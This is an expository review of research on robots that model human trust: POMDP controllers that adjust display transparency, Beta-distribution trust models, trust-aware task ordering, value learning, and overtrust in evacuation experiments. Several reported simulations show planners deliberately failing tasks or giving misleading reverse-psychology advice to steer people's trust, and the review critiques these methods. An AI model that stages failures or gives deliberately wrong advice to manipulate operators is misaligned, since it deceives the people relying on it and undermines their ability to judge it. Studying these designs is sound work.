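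When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30 percent chance of gunmen. Obeying then carries an average penalty of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while ignoring the robot and wearing heavy armour carries a penalty of 7 seconds. In general, the average penalty for light armour is 3 + 20p seconds, where p is the chance of gunmen, so obeying without further evidence gives the lower average penalty only if p is below 20 percent.

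| Robot recommends | Chance of gunmen | Obey | Do the opposite | Know for certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light armour | 30% | 9 s | 7 s | 4.2 s |
| Heavy armour | 70% | 7 s | 17 s | 5.8 s |

A participant who always obeyed the robot would spend an average of 120 seconds per mission searching and recovering. One who ignored it and always wore heavy armour would spend 105 seconds, and one who always knew where the gunmen were would spend 75. The recommendation alone is therefore useless to someone who only wants to save time, because heavy armour is the better choice whatever the robot recommends.

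The thermal images can help, especially when the robot recommends light armour. A participant who would otherwise follow that recommendation could save up to 4.8 seconds by reading the images perfectly, compared with 1.2 seconds when the robot recommends heavy armour. But reading them takes time, which the controller has to weigh against the potential savings.

### A model with two hidden states

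A POMDP has hidden states, observations, rewards, and actions that can change the hidden states. Here the hidden states combine low or high trust with low or high workload, and the observations are the operator's agreement and response time. The "actions" include everything about a recommendation that might affect the operator: which armour the robot recommends, whether its previous recommendation was right, and which display it uses. There are 12 combinations of these, but the controller can choose only the display.

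The model is Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the model, an operator who has distrusted the robot for ten buildings is therefore no harder to win back than one who has just begun to distrust it.

To fit the model, Akash and colleagues recruited 221 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks. Everyone did one mission with each display, in random order. The researchers excluded 25 people because they had taken more than about 40 seconds on at least one answer and probably weren't paying attention. The other 196 made about 8,800 decisions in total.

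The model was small because it assumed that all participants shared one set of probabilities and that trust and workload changed independently of each other. Modeling the two separately requires 48 transition probabilities, 24 for each, while a joint model would need 144.

The fitted model gives a new participant an 87 percent probability of being in the high-trust state and a 69 percent probability of being in the high-workload state, the latter presumably because the task is unfamiliar. The effects of transparency on trust and workload varied. In most situations, the thermal images were the display most likely to turn high trust into low trust, which Akash and colleagues attribute to participants catching errors they would otherwise have followed. The images were also the most likely to keep workload high. But medium transparency relieved high workload more than low transparency did, perhaps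 because a bare recommendation left people puzzling over what to do.

### From an answer to an estimate

The running estimate, which engineers call a belief, is a probability for each hidden state. After every answer the computer predicts the new state from the transition probabilities, then weights that prediction by how well each state would explain the answer:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N

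b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the action, o is the observation, and the sum runs over all the old states. N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a new participant refuses the robot's first recommendation. In the fitted model, people with high trust refuse 2.13 percent of recommendations and people with low trust refuse 99.71 percent. Leaving out the transition step, the probability of high trust falls from 0.871 to

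(0.871 × 0.0213) / (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.9971) = 0.13

If the participant had agreed instead, the estimate would have risen to more than 99.9 percent, so a single answer nearly determines the estimate either way.

Response time gives a less decisive answer about workload. In the fitted model, the average response takes 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload, but the two distributions overlap, and answers of around 1.2 seconds are equally likely under both. Starting from 69 percent, an answer after 3 seconds raises the probability of high workload to about 99 percent, while a quick answer after 0.8 seconds lowers it only to about 43 percent. (These figures also leave out the transition step.)

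A poor military link could add a one-second delay to the 0.8-second answer, which would raise this estimate from 43 percent to 88 percent. The controller might then withhold information from an operator who had plenty of time to read it. A designer could avoid this by measuring response time at the operator's console.

The evidence for using response time to estimate workload comes partly from peripheral detection tests, in which people react to simple signals at the edge of their vision while doing something else. The signal is always about equally easy to take in, so a slow reaction suggests that the main task is demanding. Akash and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people reacted more slowly under environmental stress and reported a higher workload. With the robot, response time also depended on the display, because seven images take longer to inspect than a one-line report,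 even for someone who finds the task easy. People also moved into the high-workload state more often when the robot recommended light armour, probably because they thought harder about a choice that could injure them.

"High workload" in this model may therefore partly mean that there was more to read or more at stake. This does little harm if the aim is only to save time, since the controller penalises slow answers whatever their cause, but it would be a serious weakness in a system meant to detect exhausted or overloaded operators.

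### Choosing a display

The controller maximises a weighted sum of two rewards:

R = ζ · R_T + (1 − ζ) · R_W

R_T is the negative of the expected search and recovery time, R_W is the negative of the expected response time, and ζ is a weight between 0 and 1. Akash and colleagues tried three weights. At 0.50, the controller minimises total time, which was also the participants' goal. A second of searching or recovering counts about ten times as much as a second of deciding at 0.91, and 19 times as much at 0.95. The higher weights would suit a mission in which an injury is much worse than a 20-second delay.

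Exact solutions take too long to compute for POMDPs of realistic size, so the researchers used an approximation called Q-MDP. It calculates the expected reward of each display in each state, including discounted rewards from later buildings, as if the controller could see the operator's true state. Then it averages each display's values across the states, weighted by the current belief, and picks the display with the highest average.

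Suppose, with invented figures, that the rest of a mission will cost these amounts of time:

| Display | If trust is high | If trust is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare recommendation | 110 s | 95 s |
| Thermal images | 104 s | 99 s |

The policy shows the images when the probability of high trust is above 40 percent and the bare recommendation when it is below. At 87 percent, the images have an expected cost of about 103 seconds, compared with 108 for the bare recommendation. At 13 percent, the bare recommendation has the lower expected cost, at about 97 seconds compared with 100.

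Q-MDP assumes that all uncertainty about the operator will disappear after the next action, so it never picks a display to gain information about them. This probably matters little here, since a single answer almost reveals the trust state.

With equal weights, the controller never showed the thermal images and used medium transparency most of the time. With the higher weights, it showed the images when high trust was very likely, to stop people from accepting recommendations too readily.

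However, the controller's way of valuing decisions has a gap, because in the formula for R_T the chance of gunmen depends on the robot's recommendation but not on whether the operator agrees with it. Agreeing with a light-armour recommendation always counts as a loss of 9 seconds, and refusing as a loss of 7. But an operator who has seen the thermal images will tend to agree when the rooms look empty and refuse when they don't, so agreeing should count as a loss of less than 9 seconds for that operator.

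The formula counts the images as useful only if they change how often operators agree overall. By that measure, an operator who switches from agreeing to refusing when the robot recommends light armour gains 2 seconds, whereas reading the images perfectly would gain 4.8. The same measure makes the ideal operator one who wears heavy armour in every building. Akash and colleagues say that images were absent under equal weights because they cause long response times, but the controller also undervalues images, which probably contributed.

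In the convoy experiments' terms, the formula covers an operator's general willingness to accept recommendations but not how well the operator tells correct ones from incorrect ones. Herse, Vitale and Williams combine a trust POMDP with signal detection theory, which treats these separately, in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*. This looks like a promising way to fill the gap, though their evidence comes from simulation.

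### Results with new participants

Two further online studies tested the controller. All the participants did three missions each, again in random order.

| Study | People kept | Missions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting the model | 196 of 221 | Fixed low, fixed medium, fixed high |
| First test | 100 of 120 | Fixed high, adaptive (0.50), adaptive (0.95) |
| Second test | 97 of 104 | Fixed medium, fixed high, adaptive (0.91) |

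Among the fixed displays, people made the best decisions with high transparency, followed by medium and then low, but they answered faster with low or medium transparency than with high. The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and higher values of the weight ζ moved the results closer to fixed high transparency. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer.

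So the controller offered a trade-off that an engineer could tune. It did not beat every fixed display on both measures, and showing the thermal images every time would have led to more correct decisions. According to the paper's abstract, adjusting transparency can "optimize" the team's performance, but this is true only for a chosen weighting of the two measures. In the statistical tests, the choice of policy significantly affected both measures, but that doesn't establish that adapting was better than not adapting.

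A robot can also easily get an intermediate result without a model of the operator. Suppose the images cut search and recovery time from 120 to 90 seconds per mission but raise answering time from 20 to 60. A robot that tossed a coin at each building to decide whether to show them would average 105 and 40 seconds. An adaptive controller is worth its added complexity only if it does better, for example by reaching 95 and 40. None of the missions used a random mix of displays, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of responding to the operator from the benefit of showing the images some of the time.

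A simple fixed rule would have been another useful comparison. The robot could show the images only when it recommends light armour, which is when they are most useful. This rule doesn't require an estimate of trust, and it might provide much of the benefit of an adaptive controller.

### What the trust estimate measures

The fitted probabilities link agreement so closely to high trust that the "trust" state is little more than a record of whether the person agreed last time. Akash and colleagues fitted the state to behaviour alone, so nothing in the procedure ties it to the attitude that Lee and See define as trust.

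In this task, an operator can often agree with the robot without trusting it. An operator who thinks the robot's reports are no better than a coin toss would see a 50 percent chance of gunmen at every building. Light armour would then take her 13 seconds on average, so she would wear heavy armour everywhere. She would agree with every heavy-armour recommendation and refuse every light-armour one. The robot recommends each about half the time, so the model would class her as trusting at roughly half of the buildings, although she never trusts the robot.

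Something like this may have happened among the real participants. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the fitted probability that a participant would move to high trust was above 91 percent. Akash and colleagues call this overtrust, since the robot was right only 70 percent of the time, and attribute it to caution. But caution alone seems enough to explain it, because heavy armour was the better choice by 10 seconds on average.

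The same figure means that a participant who has just refused the robot is very likely to count as trusting again if the robot recommends heavy armour at the next building. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia, so a state that can drop to 13 percent and return to more than 90 within two buildings looks more like a forecast of the participant's next choice than like trust.

Predicting whether an operator will accept a recommendation can still be useful, and for that purpose it may not matter what the hidden state is called. The name does matter when the controller uses that state to choose a display. A participant who refuses a wrong recommendation after studying the images has well-calibrated trust, but the model records low trust, and in low-risk situations the controller then picks a display to raise it.

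Akash and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. Trust and workload may influence each other. Also, the display never changed during the missions used to fit the model, while the adaptive controller sometimes changed it rapidly from building to building. People may find these changes confusing, or may wonder why the robot has suddenly started to show pictures. The model omits such effects because they couldn't have appeared in the fitting data. Refitting it to missions with changing displays would help, and the two tests had already produced such data.

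The results also call for caution because the participants earned $1.50 for the whole session, worked unsupervised and faced no danger. The 20-second penalty probably mattered to people who earn money by finishing tasks quickly, but a soldier deciding whether to believe a robot about gunmen has very different reasons to hesitate. The fitted probabilities almost certainly don't apply to other settings, although the trade-off between reading time and correct decisions may well have a similar shape there.

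### Perceived risk and self-confidence

Later work at Purdue has added states that the armour model left out. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) fitted a POMDP to data from 340 people who had automated help in avoiding obstacles. Their model includes the person's confidence in doing the task alone, which could explain some refusals better than low trust does. For example, a participant who is good at reading thermal images may overrule a robot that she considers fairly reliable. Williams and colleagues left the design of a controller to future work.

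A Purdue doctoral thesis, *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, analyses how trust and workload interact, and more recent models from the same laboratory treat the link as weak. Even if the link is weak, workload may affect compliance directly, which the armour model rules out. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that perceived workload influenced people's use of automation, as it seemed to among the Army aviators.

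*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) treats perceived risk as a separate state alongside trust and workload, which is the most relevant addition for the armour task. The study also moved from an online game to a driving simulator, as Akash and colleagues had recommended.

In the simulator, people followed a route in a car that could drive itself, and they could switch the automation on or off whenever they liked. Construction zones forced the car into the oncoming lane. At some intersections the simulation paused, and drivers rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident on a scale from 0 to 100. Each rating follows an equation such as

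T(k+1) = a · T(k) + b · d(k) + c

where T is trust, k counts seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. This is a step-by-step version of the first-order equation that Lee and See report. If a is 0.99, for instance, the time constant is about 100 seconds, so trust in this model can have real inertia. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, if perceived risk is below another, or if workload is above a third.

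### One model for everyone, or one for each person

Jeevanandam and Jain fitted these equations separately to each of 16 drivers. The model has only 12 parameters, and about eight minutes of driving can be enough to estimate them. The model fitted several drivers well. For most drivers, reliance depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Workload affected reliance for only one driver, perhaps because the drivers had no second task.

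If people differ this much, a controller that uses one set of probabilities for everyone will be wrong about some of them. A driver who switches the automation off because the road looks dangerous may trust it as much as before, so an explanation meant to restore her trust would be unnecessary. This also fits the low average correlation between trust and reliance that Patton and Wickens found across people.

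The laboratory's newest estimator, from August 2026, allows for inconsistency between the driver's reports and behaviour. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, note that researchers rarely have enough data on one person to work out how random errors in that person's answers are distributed. Their estimator keeps a range of possible values instead of a probability for each state. The range widens every second to allow for unknown influences and narrows when the driver's use of the automation or a new rating rules out some values. If no value fits everything the driver has done and said, the computer refits the model at the next rating.

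One driver, for example, tended to rely on the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65, on scales from 0 to 1. If that driver switched the automation on, the estimator could discard most combinations of high risk and low trust.

Twenty people took part in the test, but the analysis excludes three who never changed their use of the automation during the part of the drive used for fitting and two who crashed. For 11 of the remaining 15, at least 75 percent of their later ratings were compatible with the estimated range. Judging from the percentages, most drivers gave only about four ratings in the test phase, which weakens this evidence. A wide range is also easier to match than a narrow one, and the widths varied greatly. For two drivers whose ratings always agreed with the estimate, the range covered on average 0.4 percent of all possible values for one and 38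 percent for the other.

As a stricter test, Jeevanandam and Jain forecast whether drivers would be using the automation up to a minute later, and scored the forecasts on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 60 seconds, their estimator averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a particle filter, a standard probabilistic method, and 0.68 for a model that ignored everything the driver did after the fitting phase. At 15 seconds, the estimator led the particle filter by only 0.02. The forecasts got better over longer horizons, whereas forecasts normally get worse, and with so few drivers part of the pattern may be chance.

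The simulated car never made a mistake, but the drivers did not know this in advance. The two driving studies therefore cover changes in the road but not failures of the car, and they can't show whether the estimator would detect that a driver kept trusting a faulty car. The estimator has also not yet controlled anything, and Jeevanandam and Jain name closed-loop use as the next step.

They do cite seven earlier studies in which closed loops "led to measurable improvements in performance and safety". One is the armour experiment, where the improvement depended on which fixed display was used for comparison. Another is the laboratory's own *The Role of Dispositional Trust in Adaptive Automation for Trust Calibration* (2025), which deals with people's general tendency to trust machines. A controller could plausibly be adjusted for this tendency before it has data on a new operator.

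### When a better display would be enough

Adaptive transparency is worthwhile only if showing more information has a drawback. The thermal images had one because participants had to interpret raw evidence, but other displays may not. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which higher transparency improved the accuracy of people's decisions about automated advice, as well as their decision time, perceived workload and trust. An engineer could leave a display like that on high transparency all the time. In the same experiment, feedback designed to calibrate people's trust did not improve accuracy, with or without the more transparent display.

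The armour robot could instead mark the suspicious patch in the one thermal image that matters. If people could check that patch in half a second, a controller would have much less to trade off. But the robot might mark the wrong patch, and people who looked only there would lose some of the independent check that the full set of images provides.

Where information does take time to absorb, the stakes may be a better guide for choosing what to display than the operator's state of mind, because designers can often calculate them in advance. A review of interfaces for autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), proposes adjusting the detail, timing and format of explanations to both the operational risk and the remote operator's condition. It also finds that explanations improve understanding more consistently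 than they improve trust. A controller designed to improve understanding would need a measure other than compliance, such as whether operators reject the recommendations they should reject.

In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada focus on detecting when a person's trust is poorly calibrated and correcting it then, instead of relying on continuous transparency. This would spare operators explanations they don't need, and a display that rarely changes is less likely to confuse them. But the system would need a reasonably accurate estimate of its own reliability, which a robot with an undetected fault in its thermal camera would lack.

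## Robots that choose actions using a model of human trust

The armour robot could change only its display. Other robots use an estimate of a person's trust to decide which job to attempt next or what to recommend. This gives the estimate more influence and lets them change the person's trust on purpose.

Some early work concerned people who supervise aerial robots. In 2015 Xu and Dudek built OPTIMo, a model that treats trust as a hidden quantity and infers it from the robot's performance and the supervisor's behaviour, such as stepping in to take control. In 2016 they published work on "trust-seeking" robots.

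### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that works mainly from the robot's record. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Here α stands for a person's accumulated good experience with the robot and β for the bad. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

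T = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to β. For example, a person might start with α = 6 and β = 4, with each success adding 1 to α and each failure adding 3 to β.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| One success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| One failure | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Five more successes | 12 | 7 | 0.63 |
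| A sixth success | 13 | 7 | 0.65 |

It takes six successes to repair the damage from one failure. The model also reproduces the finding that trust settles down with experience, because each new event is a smaller share of the total. If the robot succeeds with probability r, trust approaches

r · w_s / (r · w_s + (1 − r) · w_f)

where w_s and w_f are the weights for success and failure. With weights of 1 and 3, trust in a robot that is right 90 percent of the time settles at 0.75. It would settle at 0.90 only if the weights were equal. This does not have to mean undertrust, since a trust rating is not a forecast of the robot's success rate, and a person may have good reason to care more about failures.

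The same settling makes the model slow to respond when a machine suddenly gets worse. In this example, a single failure at the start would reduce trust from 0.60 to 0.46. After 90 successes and 10 failures, trust would be 0.74. If a jammer then made the robot fail every time, it would take 21 failures to bring trust below 0.50. A real operator might notice the change much sooner. Guo and Yang list as limitations their assumptions that the robot's reliability is constant and that its performance is known immediately after each task.

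The data used to test the model came from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking images for threats with the help of the drones' alerts. Each person completed 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. To predict one person's trust, the computer learned typical parameters from the other 38, adjusted them to the person's first ten ratings, and then received a new rating only every tenth trial.

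Guo and Yang's model had an average prediction error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage, because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the robot's performance and not the supervisor's behaviour, which OPTIMo normally uses. They also did not compare their model with the simplest forecast, that trust stays at its last reported value. That forecast might have done well, since most people's trust settled.

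The model still depends on people occasionally reporting their trust. Its error was 0.059 when they gave a rating every second trial and 0.085 when they gave one every 25 trials. The error in the field would probably be closer to 0.085, because operators there have little time for questionnaires.

### People whose trust the model cannot follow

Guo and Yang sorted the 39 people into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts. The trust of "oscillators" swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout.

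*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people at the University of Michigan. Each participant guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses. At each house, a drone recommended either going straight in or first sending an armoured robot, which took about 10 seconds but protected the soldier completely. A soldier who met a threat without the robot lost 5 points of health. Participants rated their trust after every house, and their pay depended partly on the soldier's health and the time taken.

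Success is harder to define in this task because saving time conflicts with avoiding injury. Bhat and colleagues counted a recommendation as a success if following it turned out better than doing the opposite. The prediction error was 0.127, larger than in the drone study, even though the computer received a rating every five houses after the first 20.

Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than either of the other groups and were less extroverted than the oscillators. Oscillators were more frustrated than the Bayesian decision makers. These differences might help a designer guess an operator's type in advance, but the sample was small and the researchers tested several traits, so the links with personality need to be replicated. The types are also partly a product of the method, which grouped people by average trust and by the size of the model's error. Oscillators are partly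 defined by how poorly the model fits them, so a robot that plans around its trust estimate would be least reliable with these people.

### Leaving the wine glass until last

In the best-known test of trust-aware planning, reported in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm helped a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves.

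| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who wants the highest score should let the robot take the glass only if its chance of success is above 75 percent, since 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0. The threshold for the can is 67 percent, and failure with a bottle loses no points. The robot can therefore earn trust by taking the bottles, even if the person doubts it at first.

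To build the planner, the researchers collected data online from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. They fitted one model of how trust changes and another of how it affects people's decisions to step in, and combined them in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner chose which object the robot picked up, so it could weigh the points from an object now against the effect on trust later.

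The robot always succeeded in the experiments, so stepping in was always a mistake. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. A comparison robot, whose model of the person ignored trust, started with the glass because it was worth the most. Among 201 people online, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. Among 20 people working with a real robot arm, the reductions were 100 and 71 percent. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly higher in both experiments.

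This is good evidence that the order of jobs matters, but weaker evidence that the robot needed a model of trust. The comparison robot used the order most likely to alarm a newcomer. No robot was tested that simply worked from the safest object to the riskiest, which would probably have done about as well. Including trust improved the model's fit to people's choices only slightly, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4 without it, and required at least three more parameters.

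Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots either. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early events affect trust more, so people who let the robot take the glass first and saw it succeed gained a lot of trust at once. The trust-aware robot's advantage came from having people's trust when it reached for the glass.

Moving three bottles safely is also rather weak evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass. The model has a single trust variable for the whole robot, so success with a bottle raises trust in its handling of the glass. This did no harm here because the robot could handle the glass. If the robot were good with bottles but bad with glasses, the same order of work would produce overtrust when the stakes were highest.

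Chen and colleagues simulated that case. They gave the robot a 90 percent chance of dropping the glass, lowered the value of a bottle to 0.3 points, and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to gauge the simulated person's trust. If the person did not step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

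Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average and a policy that maximised trust scored −1.65, so maximising trust did not maximise the team's score. Both scores are poor compared with the 2.9 points the team would earn, 2 for the can and 0.9 for the bottles, if the person took the glass and left the rest to the robot. A warning light that meant "I will probably drop this" might get much closer to that score than staged failures did. The planner could not choose a warning because the arm could not communicate in words and had no other signal.

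### Learning what the person values

A person may also reject good advice because their priorities differ from the robot's. In the search missions, one person may accept injuries to save time, while another sends the armoured robot everywhere. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested a robot that learned this preference from people's choices.

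The robot uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. It starts with a range of possible weights that the person might place on health relative to time. If the person sends the armoured robot where the threat is low, a high weight for health becomes more likely. The calculation accounts for trust because someone who trusts the robot may follow a recommendation they would not have chosen themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their preferences.

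Each participant played three missions of 40 sites with three versions of the robot. The first version assumed that the person shared its priorities. The second learned the person's priorities and used them to predict their behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The third learned the person's priorities and adopted them. Learning started from an estimate based on earlier participants in one experiment, with 30 people, and from no information in another, with 24.

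| Starting estimate | Robot | Average trust | Advice followed, out of 40 | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | Does not learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61 |
| Informed | Learns, does not adapt | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60 |
| Informed | Adapts | 0.72 | 36.0 | 56 |
| None | Does not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 46 |
| None | Learns, does not adapt | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49 |
| None | Adapts | 0.65 | 35.6 | 52 |

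When the robot started with no information, adapting clearly increased trust and reduced workload. When it started with information, adapting made no difference to trust, and people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot in future than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it less predictable. A sensible default for everyone seems to have increased trust at least as much as personal adjustment did, although this compares different groups of students.

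Performance, measured as the health and time remaining weighted by each person's stated priorities, did not differ significantly between the robots in either experiment. The display showed the drone's threat reading, which was usually enough for people to decide well on their own. The adaptive robot mostly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. As a result, people trusted it more and found it less tiring to work with. But an adviser that agrees with the operator is also less likely to correct a mistake, so the rise in trust is not evidence of better calibration.

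*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which shared priorities mattered more to trust when threats were common. A robot whose priorities differed from the person's lost little trust when 30 percent of sites contained a threat, but much more when 70 percent did. In one case, the robot and person agreed perfectly but trust was still low, because both were extremely cautious and threats were rare.

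This happens because the simulated person judges advice by its outcome. Someone who considers an injury nine times as bad as a delay should send the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is 30 percent. But 70 percent of such sites will have no threat, and the model will record the advice there as a failure. Good advice therefore steadily lowers trust, and a planner rewarded for trust would have a reason to give worse advice that looks right more often.

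### Reverse psychology

A planner also needs to predict what people will do when they distrust the robot. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compared two models of this behaviour in a simulated search of 15 sites, where the robot advised a person whether to wear protective gear. In the disuse model, a distrustful person ignores the robot's advice and follows their own judgement. In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

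Under the second assumption, a robot is more likely to get a person with low trust to wear the gear by advising against it. If trust is 0.2, correct advice leads to the right action 20 percent of the time, and wrong advice 80 percent. The wrong advice also lowers trust further, which makes the person even more predictable. Very low trust is therefore about as valuable as very high trust to a planner rewarded only for the mission.

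Near the midpoint, the planner tended to lower trust, because Guo and colleagues had given failures twice the weight of successes and low trust was therefore quicker to reach. The policy resulted from the assumption about behaviour and a reward that put no value on honest advice, not from any instruction to mislead people.

The results below are for an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

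| Robot assumes that a distrustful person | The person actually | Bonus for gaining trust | Mission score | Final trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | No | −768 | 0.22 |
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | Yes | −833 | 0.35 |
| Does the opposite | Uses own judgement | No | −809 | 0.22 |
| Does the opposite | Uses own judgement | Yes | −763 | 0.35 |
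| Uses own judgement | Uses own judgement | No | −711 | 0.48 |

Manipulation benefits the robot if its assumption is right. If the assumption is wrong, the robot gives bad advice to someone who is ignoring it, loses trust, and scores about 100 points lower than a robot with the correct assumption.

Guo and colleagues propose the bonus in the table as a remedy for manipulation. It rewards the robot when its advice matches what the person finds at the site, which also raises trust. The bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks to almost nothing by the last site, so that the robot builds trust early and prioritizes the mission later. It removed most of the manipulation, but the robot still gave misleading advice near the end, when there was little left to gain from trust.

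A bonus for trust works in this task because only correct advice increases trust. In the later search missions, people's trust rose when the robot agreed with their priorities, so a bonus could reward flattery. A rule that the robot must always recommend what it calculates to be best would be more dependable, because no mission reward could outweigh it. However, the robot would sometimes lose points with a person who actually does the opposite of what it recommends.

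Assuming disuse also removed the manipulation, because the robot gains nothing by misleading a person who ignores it. The planner then favored high trust, but only because it assumed its own threat reading was correct. When the researchers made it treat the person's information as more accurate, it favored low trust. A robot with an undetected sensor fault would favor high trust when it should favor low trust, and would keep acting to gain unwarranted trust.

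These results all come from simulation, and it is unclear how often people do the opposite of what a robot recommends. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people. When there are only two options, defiance can also look the same as independent judgement, because anyone who rejects the advice must choose the opposite. Bhat and colleagues' 2022 missions used the same simplification and added a bonus for trust.

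### Whether machines should steer trust

A robot cannot avoid influencing trust, since any success or failure a person sees may change it. Designers who ignore this still affect trust, and may do so badly, as with the robot that reached for the wine glass first. Undertrust can waste a capable machine and overtrust can kill people, so there is a reasonable case for designing the machine to account for its effect on trust. Many people also start with easy jobs when they work with new colleagues.

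The case against robots acting to influence trust is strongest when the robot gives false advice or fails on purpose. Operators calibrate their trust by observing how the robot performs. If some failures are staged, operators can no longer judge the robot's abilities from its failures, and they may look for a fault that does not exist or dismiss a real one. An operator who discovered this would also have reason to doubt the robot's later successes. Deliberate failures by a weapon or a rescue robot could also cause harm directly.

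A planner could also estimate trust wrongly. Like the armour robot's controller, it could mistake a well-founded refusal for distrust and try to overcome it. An adversary who caused a few visible failures might make the planner keep the robot on easy jobs even after the interference stopped.

A useful test of a method of influencing trust is whether it would still work if the operator knew about it. A warning would, and so would starting with easy jobs, provided that those jobs are real evidence about the harder ones, but misleading advice would not. Air defence crews already practise with false tracks in exercises, which teaches them about failures without deceiving them about the equipment they rely on. That seems a better way to reduce overtrust than having a robot drop things on purpose.

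### People who followed a robot they had seen fail

The Beta model predicts that people who see a robot fail will trust it less, and the planners are built on the assumption that they will then rely on it less. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) put both assumptions to a hard test at Georgia Tech. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, they had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room, then staged a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm.

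Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot." For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. When participants later opened a door and found smoke, the robot was waiting with its lights on. It pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

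All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. With the example weights used above, one failure would leave a newcomer's trust at 0.46, and a planner would predict that about half of these 13 people would refuse. Even if each of them had an 80 percent chance of following, the chance that all 13 would follow is only about 5 percent.

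The researchers also tested more obvious robot failures with another 16 people, bringing the total to 42. According to Robinette's figures in R&D World, 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. So 11 of the additional 16 followed it, some after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Some people obeyed even when the robot directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

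The researchers suggest that people may have seen the robot as an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. People might also have thought that a robot built for evacuations would know the exits even if it was bad at finding a meeting room. If so, they trusted it more for one task than the other, and its earlier mistake was weak evidence of how it would perform in the emergency. Some may have guessed that the fire was part of a study and that they were supposed to follow the robot. The experiment measured reliance, and someone in smoke may follow a robot she doubts because she doesn't know what else to do.

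People's trust in a robot seems to depend heavily on the setting. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used virtual mazes to study how a robot's performance affects people's decision to use it again. A model fitted to data from such a maze could badly underestimate how many people would follow a failing robot in a real corridor.

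A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), found that 95 percent of its 112 participants followed a robot towards a distant and less familiar exit after a smoke alarm. The sample size makes the evidence that people tend to follow robots much more convincing. But this robot had given participants no reason to doubt it, so following it was not overtrust, and the result adds less to the finding about robots that had already failed.

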